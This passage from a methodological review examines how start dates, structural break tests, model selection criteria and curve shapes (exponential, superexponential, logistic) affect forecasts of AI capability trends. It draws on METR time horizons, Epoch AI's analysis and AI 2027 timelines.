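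In a rough calculation from METR's estimates, the doubling time depends heavily on the start date. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to 138 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), a doubling every 126 days. From o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5, it rose from 94 to 138 minutes, a doubling every 204 days. An analyst could therefore report a marked acceleration or none by moving the start date seven weeks. On the new tasks, the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 is 137 days, so the evidence for a one-time bump depended partly on the task suite.

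Greenblatt counted o3 in 2025, the year of its public release, though OpenAI had announced it in December 2024. A later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months (107 days). By then, more models had been released in 2025 and METR had changed its tasks. Analysts of training compute face the same choice of start date.

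### Testing for a break at an unknown date

A *structural break* is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes. An analyst who starts a series in 2024 because growth looks faster from then on is claiming a break in that year, which econometricians have a test for.

The test is simple if the analyst fixed the date before seeing the data. Fit one line to the whole series, then fit a line that may change at that date, and compare how far the points miss each of them:

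F = ((SSR₀ − SSR₁)/q) / (SSR₁/(n − k))

Here SSR₀ is the sum of the squared misses for the single line, SSR₁ is the sum for the broken line, n is the number of points, k is the number of coefficients in the broken line, and q is the number of coefficients the break adds. The Wald statistic, which many programs report, is q times F in this setting. If the break adds one coefficient, such as a change in slope, a long series with no break gives a Wald statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time. This is the usual rule that an estimate should lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

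The 5% false-positive rate does not hold for someone who looks at the chart and picks the date where the line seems to bend, because they have in effect compared all the dates and kept one with a large statistic. Even with no break, the largest statistic among dates in the middle 70% of a long series exceeds 3.84 roughly a third of the time.

In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed testing the largest statistic itself. Donald Andrews worked out how large it gets by chance, published critical values in 1993, and corrected some of them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003). The Quandt–Andrews test has four steps:

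1. Set aside the dates near each end, usually the first and last 15% of the observations, because a line through very few points can take almost any slope.
2. Fit the broken line at every remaining date and compute the F or Wald statistic.
3. Keep the largest statistic. Its date is the most likely date of a break.
4. Compare it with the critical value for a maximum.

For one coefficient and 15% trimming, the 5% critical value is about 8.7 (8.85 in the 1993 table, 8.68 in later simulations). The change in slope must therefore be about 2.9 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 1.96 for a date fixed beforehand. If both the level and the slope may change, the critical value is about 11.7, compared with 5.99 for a fixed date.

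According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, tests based on the maximum of the statistic have much less power to detect a real break than tests that average it over all dates. The averaged versions suit an analyst who only wants to know whether growth was steady.

AI trends also do not fit the assumptions behind the tables well. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values perform poorly when the explanatory variable is highly persistent or when some observations are noisier than others. In a capability trend, the explanatory variable is the date, which always rises, and the newest time horizons are much less certain than most older ones. O'Reilly and Whelan recommend a *wild bootstrap*, in which the analyst computes a critical value for the series being tested. In one version, the analyst fits a single line with no break,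 randomly keeps or flips the sign of each point's miss, and adds the misses back to the line to make an artificial series. The analyst then runs the whole search on thousands of such series, records the largest statistic from each, and uses the 95th percentile of those as the critical value.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared misses, with a minimum number of points in each segment. The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, using critical values that allow for the search. With twelve points and at least three per segment, there are seven possible placements for one break, ten for two breaks, and only one for three. Twelve points can hardly support more than one break. Three breaks would mean four separate lines with eight coefficients,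 which is close to the extreme overfitting of a polynomial through every point.

The available data may not be enough to detect even one change in the trend. For example, twelve AI models might be spread evenly over six years, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings around the trend line, while the true doubling time falls from 196 to 131 days. A test at the correct date, fixed beforehand, would detect the change about 60% of the time if it came halfway through the period, and about 35% of the time if it came 18 months before the end. A search over all dates would miss it more often because the critical value is higher.

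Data points in real series are also unevenly spread over time. METR's series includes only three AI models from before 2023, so a test for a break around 2022 would compare a line through three points with everything that came later. If such a test found no break, that would be weak evidence that growth was steady.

### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most systematic public study of the question, the group compared curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four measures:

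- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the new tasks
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which an AI model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools

Epoch AI made four versions of each data set. One kept only the frontier series, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the frontier series into daily values, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a straight line between records. Interpolating prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, but it adds no information, since hundreds of daily values may come from a dozen AI models.

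Three of the eight curves used straight lines. The first was a single line, and the second was a line with at most one break, at a date the fitting procedure chose. The third, the reasoning split, fitted one line to *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other AI models. The remaining five curves bent smoothly upward: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Four measures, four preparations and eight curves make 128 combinations.

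For each combination, Epoch AI fitted the curve to an early part of the data, predicted the observations in a later window, then added one observation and repeated. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI computed the typical error for the next point and for windows of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, but chose six months as the main criterion in advance. This removed one opportunity for data snooping, because nobody could pick the window in which an accelerating curve did best.

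Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 on. The reasoning split, which fits reasoning models separately from other AI models, predicted best across these three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several of the smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

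The high-level conclusions held under all four preparations, but the three positive results are not independent, because the measures cover many of the same AI models and the ECI draws partly on mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI also points out that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. WeirdML may show no acceleration because recent training did not target its restrictive format. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real break.

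Epoch AI tested its rankings by dropping single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily values, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. It kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, and describes the method as approximate and not a formal statistical test. The trials show whether the winner's rank depends on one AI model, but not how often the best of eight curves would beat a straight line by luck if growth had been steady. White's Reality Check, a test from finance, addresses that kind of question.

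The reasoning split also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses more information. The analyst must know whether a future AI model is a reasoning model to place it on one of the two lines, while the other curves require only its date. Nobody could have fitted the second line before the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, so the earliest windows can't show how well the split predicts.

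### Whether the reasoning split was fixed in advance

The ordinary critical value of 3.84 applies if the reasoning split counts as a hypothesis fixed before anyone saw the data. If someone chose the split because of a pattern in the data, the critical value should be higher.

There is a decent case for the lower threshold, because Epoch AI did not have to search the chart for a date. The split depends on how developers trained each model, not on its score. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Anyone could have predicted then that the new training method would speed up progress, and later results could have tested that prediction.

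But Epoch AI ran its test in April 2026, when the bend was already well known. Kwa and colleagues had seen faster growth among AI models from 2024 in their early exploratory work, and METR's January table showed it again. If the bend had come in mid-2023, analysts would probably have found a plausible cause in that year instead. The date of the bend is also uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* places the acceleration of the ECI in early 2024, some months before any reasoning model was available. Epoch AI itself says "reasoning" stands for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

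The fairest test searches for a break only within a period when one was plausible on other grounds, which Andrews's method allows. If that period is the middle tenth of the series, the critical value is about 6, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed in advance. An acceleration with a test statistic between those values is significant only if the date is treated as fixed in advance.

Later AI models provide a cleaner test because they could not have influenced the choice of curve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026. That is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra, so progress did not return to the earlier, slower trend and may have sped up again.

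### The comparison dates in METR's Anthropic assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has influenced forecasts more than any other recent claim of an acceleration. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

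The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes AI models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this result among the important limitations.

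October 2025 is a natural start date in one respect, because it is exactly a year before the assessment. But it is also just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which Greenblatt found significantly better than expected. Starting the recent period just before an unusually strong model is likely to make growth look faster. The bend was also already visible on the chart when METR began work in August 2026, so METR must have chosen the date with some knowledge of the data.

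A rough calculation suggests that the choice of date alone does not explain the result. The natural logarithm of the ratio of 1.9 is 0.64, and the width of METR's interval implies a standard error of about 0.16. The estimate would then be four standard errors from no acceleration, giving a Wald statistic of about 16, well above the 8.7 needed after a full search over dates. However, this calculation assumes the interval is accurate, and with few points the proper critical value would be higher. The more serious problem is that one reasonable set of choices lowers the ratio to 1.1.

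The baseline matters as much as the break date. METR compares the past year with the nineteen months before it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the baseline for this comparison as the previous twelve months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that development is about twice as fast as a year ago. These comparisons would all give the same result if growth had been perfectly steady before October 2025, but otherwise their results could differ considerably.

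Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline. According to Cotra, it defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Using the fastest earlier rate reduces the risk of finding an acceleration only because the comparison period was slow, which METR gives as one reason its own estimate could be too high. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold, but its interval extends well above and below 2.

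A single jump can also look like faster growth. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line through eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above that line, within the margin of error. Claude Mythos Preview, from a new class of more capable models, scored 5.8 points above it. Adding a 5.8-point jump to the usual 13.6 points would make that year's progress 1.4 times the usual amount. But if the slope has not changed, progress would return to 13.6 points the following year.

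Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public AI models alone could fit this pattern but argues that its unreleased models rule it out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If the baseline contains only released models, adding unreleased ones also changes the inclusion rule at about the time of the suspected break.

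dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart under different assumptions. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, and with a ten-week delay before the slope changed, it was 1.69 times. So the jump accounts for some of METR's ratio but apparently not all of it. Two of the unreleased AI models share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that each pair comes from the same underlying training run, which would mean fewer independent points than the chart suggests. dprkay also allows that the whole change might be noise.

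The choice of developer also affects the explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but it steepened by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this later change may be the same effect of reasoning training, arriving late. This would explain why the ratio for all developers is only 1.4, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration is already in the baseline. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low or that its AI models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

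A break test cannot distinguish between these explanations. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't fully check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR may therefore have better support for its conclusion than the published trend provides.

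### The forecast that rests on METR's ratio

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the largest single influence on the change.

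They infer from it that AI is currently making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of the 0.9 excess over 1 is 0.72. The same calculation gives 1.3 with the ratio for all developers. Across METR's full range of analysis choices, from 1.1 to 2.9, it gives results from 1.1, which would be barely any speedup, to 2.5.

Lifland and colleagues use several methods, and most of the results fall in 2027:

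| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that AI provides per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's simulation, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

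This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods, like the twenty closely related fits, are not independent. They draw heavily on Anthropic's recent history, and some use METR's ratio directly. Employees' estimates depend less on benchmark trends and give the latest date. The simulation also gives later dates when Lifland and colleagues add a second condition, that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

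Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. A forecaster who trusted the simulation should therefore assume that a noisy measurement of 1.7 is probably somewhat too high, and choose a value between it and the earlier forecast. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 skips this adjustment. Lifland and colleagues consider whether the simulation was wrong, which would justify giving it less weight, but they call that analysis highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusion about the cause.

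## Choosing between exponential, superexponential and S-shaped curves

After choosing a measure, a set of AI models and a start date, a forecaster still has to choose the curve's shape. Five shapes come up most often in arguments about time horizons. In the formulas, h is the time horizon, t is the time since the start of the series, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Behavior |
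|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log₂ h = a + bt | 2 | The doubling time stays constant |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | log₂ h = a + bt + ct² | 3 | If c is positive, the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero |
| Power law in the logarithm | log₂ h = a + bt^c | 3 | Faster than exponential if c is above 1, slower if it is below 1 |
| Hyperbolic | h = A/(T − t)^q | 3 | The horizon becomes infinite at date T |
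| Logistic | h = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 3 | Growth in h is fastest at date m, when h is half the ceiling K |

The exponential is a special case of both the quadratic (c = 0) and the power law (c = 1). The power law also depends on which date counts as t = 0, so the analyst makes a choice that isn't included in the number of parameters.

### Why the curves agree for so long

Suppose growth speeds up steadily from two doublings a year to three over a three-year series. On a log scale, the true curve is then quadratic, but a straight line with 2.5 doublings a year never misses it by more than 0.19 doublings, or 14%. According to METR, error bars on a single time horizon have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, so they would hide a gap of this size. One year after the last data point, the gap is 0.85 doublings, a factor of 1.8, and measuring one new AI model still could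 not show which curve is right. After three years, the gap is 3.2 doublings, a factor of nine.

Changing the acceleration scales both gaps by the same factor. For any quadratic, if the forecast period is as long as the data period, the gap at the end of the forecast is 17 times the largest gap within the data.

A logistic curve also starts out almost exponential. If E is the exponential that it follows at the beginning, then

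h = E × (1 − h/K)

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential that matches its early growth. At its inflection point it is still just one doubling behind, and it falls behind quickly only after that.

Analysts can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but not the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling K and moving the midpoint m one doubling time later barely changes the early part of the curve. Repeating this ten times raises the ceiling about a thousandfold, and the curve still fits the early points about as well.

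### What AIC, BIC and leave-one-out scores measure

A quadratic always fits the past at least as well as a straight line, because it can become one. Information criteria correct for this by charging for each parameter. For a least-squares fit, the two most common are

AIC = n × ln(SSR/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(SSR/n) + k × ln n

where n is the number of points, k is the number of parameters and SSR is the sum of the squared misses. Lower values are better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the fitted curve would predict new data of the same kind as the old. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates how probable the data are under each curve, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand.

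With twelve AI models, the quadratic beats the exponential on AIC if it reduces the SSR by more than 15%, and on BIC if it reduces it by more than 19%. The small-sample correction to AIC raises the first threshold to about 32%. An extra parameter that fits only noise reduces the SSR by about 10% on average. With a scatter of 0.6 doublings, the real acceleration in the example above would reduce it by only about another 5%, so these criteria would often miss it.

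To compute a *leave-one-out score*, the analyst omits one observation, refits the curve to the rest, and records the probability of the omitted observation under the refitted curve. The analyst repeats this for every observation and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. A higher score is better.

The result of testing a curve on omitted data depends on what the analyst omits. Omitting one task result hardly tests the trend, because the AI model's other results already show its ability. Omitting a whole AI model is a harder test, but others were usually released shortly before and after it, so the curve only has to fill a gap. Only omitting the newest AI model resembles forecasting, and that model was usually released a few months after the rest.

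AIC and leave-one-out scores estimate a curve's errors on new observations from the same period, and BIC measures how well the curve accounts for the observations already made, so none of these scores measures accuracy far outside the data. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves tested predictions six months ahead, which is closer to what forecasters do, but many forecasts of time horizons extend several years ahead.

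### Four curves through METR's data

Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows that past results do little to show which curve AI progress follows. Moss used item-response analysis, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together. Here, AI models take the place of students and METR's tasks take the place of questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random component because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Moss modeled ability as a function of release date, using four alternative curves. The analysis is Bayesian, so Moss began with a prior distribution for each parameter and updated it on the results.

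Three of the curves were the exponential (a straight line in ability), the quadratic and the power law. The fourth was an S-curve in ability with four parameters. It differs from the logistic in the table, because a horizon can grow enormously before its logarithm levels off. The leave-one-out scores of the four differed by at most about 6 points, and Moss concluded that the data could not choose between them. These are the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches two thresholds, with 95% intervals:

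| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

A 125-year horizon is 10.6 doublings beyond a one-month horizon. The exponential takes 46 months to complete those doublings and the quadratic takes 25, so the gap between their dates grows from 10 months to 31. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date stayed very close to the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

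The first fits used only METR's second task suite, without the AI models from before GPT-4. A METR staff member replied that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favor the exponential or a power law that is only slightly faster. The objection is reasonable because a strongly accelerating curve has to be nearly flat in the early years. Moss then refitted the four curves to all the data, and the scores differed by even less, at most about 3 points. The longer series has a visible kink that none of the four smooth curves can reproduce. Moss thought a line with a break around the release of o1 might fit better but did not test one.

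The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The exponential and quadratic intervals for the date when AI reaches a 125-year horizon overlap by only nine months, so either one alone would mislead a reader about how much can be inferred from the data.

### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they published in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

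The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic and 340 for METR's exponential. METR records horizons in minutes, so these correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The measure of error produces much of this difference. METR fitted its line to logarithms, so a 20% miss counts the same for every AI model. In squared minutes, a 20% miss on GPT-5's 138 minutes counts about 650 times as much as a 20% miss on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. The error therefore depends almost entirely on the last few AI models. Ge and colleagues chose the logistic's parameters to minimize this error, whereas METR's line minimizes a different one. The logistic also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues warn that the errors are not directly comparable for these reasons.

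The same problem had earlier led to the opposite conclusion. Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong reported that a hyperbolic curve fit the horizons much better than an exponential. On that curve, depending on the exponent q, the horizon would become infinite in November 2025 (q = 1), May 2026 (q = 2) or November 2026 (q = 3).

Another user checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the raw scale. This gave a total error of 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential. When the user fitted the exponential to the raw horizons too, its error dropped to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both fits used logarithms. The first user accepted the correction.

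The original analysis also contained a hint that the exponential fit better. The hyperbola's error kept falling as the exponent q rose to 40, and a hyperbola turns into an exponential as q grows and T moves further away in proportion. The author considered only values of q up to 3, partly because such exponents are usually around 1 in physical systems, and partly to keep the date of the infinite horizon within a few months of the date of the one-month horizon.

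A log scale suits time horizons better, because the measurement error is roughly proportional to the horizon. But a fair comparison does not rule out every alternative to the exponential. The user who found the mistake also tried an S-curve and a double exponential on the raw horizons, and both fit the data about as well as the exponential did.

### The ceiling implied by the logistic curve

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their curve, but it can be estimated from the turning point, where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. The turning point falls between the releases of o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5 in August, with a horizon of 138 minutes. If the curve passes near those points, its ceiling is between 188 and 276 minutes, or roughly 3 to 4.6 hours.

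Claude Opus 4.5, also released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a very wide interval. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is about three times the implied ceiling of roughly four hours. That result alone was not conclusive, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 7 hours without the public tasks. METR's more recent measurements, at about a week of human work, rule out a ceiling near four hours.

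The S-curve was wrong about the direction in which growth would change, but the same data show that the long-run exponential was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's 138-minute time horizon, one doubling every 196 days would have given only about 4.4 hours by February 2026.

Ge and colleagues' second curve needs a separate verdict. It multiplies two components:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning components each follow a logistic curve in release date, and the reasoning component applies only to AI models with reasoning training. The base component has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The early 2026 results therefore don't refute its timing, as they do for the single logistic, but they show that its level was too low. METR's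 later measurements show that growth had not leveled off after July.

This curve has six parameters for 15 AI models, only about seven of which are reasoning models. Its mean squared error was 204. A version with exponential components had an error of 2,875, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that S-shaped components are more plausible. But the exponential version becomes a single exponential like METR's when γ₂ is zero, so it could have come close to METR's error of 340. It did far worse because they fitted it to the task results rather than the horizons. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the shape of growth.

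The idea behind the curve is more persuasive than its fit to the data. A series of technologies, each with its own S-curve, can together look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. A forecaster then has to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning training is coming, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer that. They aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they succeed, but the title of the conference version, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, goes further than their evidence.

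### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The best-known dispute over a superexponential curve concerns the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. One of its two forecasting methods extended METR's 80% time horizons until AI could replace the best human coders. The forecasters gave 40 to 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The total time for all later doublings is finite:

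4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

With t in months, the curve can be written as

h = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

This is the hyperbolic curve from the table, with q = 6.6. It is hard to recognize early on because after one year it is only 0.3 doublings ahead of a curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. It is 1.9 doublings ahead after two years and 7.3 after three.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique in June 2025. One objection was that the date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks, so an analyst could start from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds and get the same date. The forecasters had also given the 10% no uncertainty, although the date depends heavily on it. At 8%, the curve becomes infinite after 56 months, and at 5%, after 90 months.

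titotal then fitted two superexponential curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They were almost indistinguishable over the past. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal thought that with eleven data points METR had been right to keep to a plain exponential.

Eli Lifland and the other forecasters replied that how easy the next doubling is should depend on how capable AI already is. Someone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should therefore also assume a longer first doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. This resolves the nanosecond example, but it also means that the starting horizon and the first doubling time are not independent, so an analyst should not vary one alone.

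When titotal ran the forecast backward, the superexponential version badly missed METR's earlier data. The forecasters traced much of this error to a bug in how their program estimated AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing the bug made the superexponential curve match the past much better and the exponential curve match the earliest points worse. The forecasters said the good match was partly luck, because they had not run this check before publishing.

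Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, moved Lifland's median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters still decided they should have given the superexponential curve more weight. They relied mainly on theoretical arguments and agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was not strong evidence for the curve.

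### Reasons to expect acceleration

One argument for a superexponential curve follows from the definition of a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system with at least a 50% success rate on every task human experts can do would have an infinite 50% horizon. If such a system arrives at a finite date, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before then.

The argument is sound if the system's success rate stays above 50% however long the tasks get. The *AI 2027* forecasters themselves noted that it might not, since human success rates also fall as tasks get longer. titotal finds an infinite horizon implausible because a person with almost unlimited years could accomplish so much. The argument also gives little indication of when the acceleration begins. One commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* expects growth to stay exponential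 until the last few doublings. The post's author cites AIC in favor of a hyperbola for the horizon at which AI matches human reliability, but thinks METR's own measure is probably growing exponentially.

An infinite METR time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind METR uses, and such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares the time horizon to a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, although nothing physical has become infinite.

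*AI 2027* also argues that long tasks rely on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI system that can do one-year projects may need few new skills for two-year projects, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require much new specialized knowledge. titotal objects that AI systems learn from examples, and that there are far fewer examples of long projects. Neither side has measured how much harder each doubling of task length is.

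The third reason is that AI speeds up AI research. In the simplest equation for this feedback, capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^r

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with q = 1/(r − 1). The *AI 2027* curve corresponds to an r of about 1.15.

Ord shows that this equation makes an infinite outcome look more likely than it is. If the right-hand side is A × log A, for example, growth is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Real feedback also comes in steps, because developers have to design and train each new AI system before it can help with the next. Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the duration of these steps shrinks toward zero fast enough, which Ord considers very unlikely. Strong feedback then normally produces superexponential growth that stays finite at every date. In Ord's example, the monthly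 growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, the logarithm of capability would follow a quadratic curve.

### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Limits on chips, algorithms or training data could make growth level off. Much recent progress relies on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suggests that performance may plateau where no such check exists. Ord also describes a path in which growth follows several of the curves in turn. It starts as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each step, becomes a faster exponential when the steps can't get any shorter, and then levels off. Data from the first two phases would not show when the later ones begin.

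The shape of a trend also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nguyen and Fithian note that nothing guarantees a steady relationship between human time and difficulty for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Steady progress on those tasks will look like an acceleration on METR's chart if difficulty rises slowly with human time, and like a plateau if it rises steeply.

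In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposes a default for forecasters who do not know the mechanism behind a trend. He accepts that every exponential ends but objects to assuming that it ends now. For example, forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing. Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues' logistic curve first among such mistakes and includes a chart on which the next AI model lands far above it.

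Alexander's default is Lindy's law, which holds that a process of unknown cause will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next s years is

s/(a + s)

A trend that began in 2019 and is now seven years old has a 2/9 chance (22%) of ending within two years, and its median remaining duration is seven years.

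This is a useful check on unexplained predictions of a plateau. But the result depends on the chosen start date, as the estimated doubling time does. If the present trend began with reasoning models in late 2024, it is about two years old, and the rule gives a 50% chance that it will end within the next two years. The rule predicts how long a trend will last but not what will follow it, so it gives no reason to prefer an exponential curve to a superexponential one.

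### Reporting several curves

When several curves fit the data about equally well, a forecaster can report the date each one predicts, together with its *prior weight*, the probability assigned to that curve before fitting. The forecaster can then adjust the weights according to how well each curve fits. One common method is to multiply each weight by e^(−AIC/2) and rescale the results to add up to 1. If one curve's AIC is one point lower than another's, its weight relative to the other grows by a factor of only 1.65, so when the scores are close, the final weights stay near the prior ones. Readers therefore need to see the prior weights and the reasons for them.

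In Moss's results, the choice of curve matters more in longer-range forecasts. If a forecaster gives the exponential and the quadratic equal weight, a rough calculation from the intervals attributes about 58% of the variance in the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon to disagreement between the curves, and about 73% for a 125-year horizon. The standard deviation of the date for the 125-year horizon is about 18 months, compared with 7 months using only the exponential.

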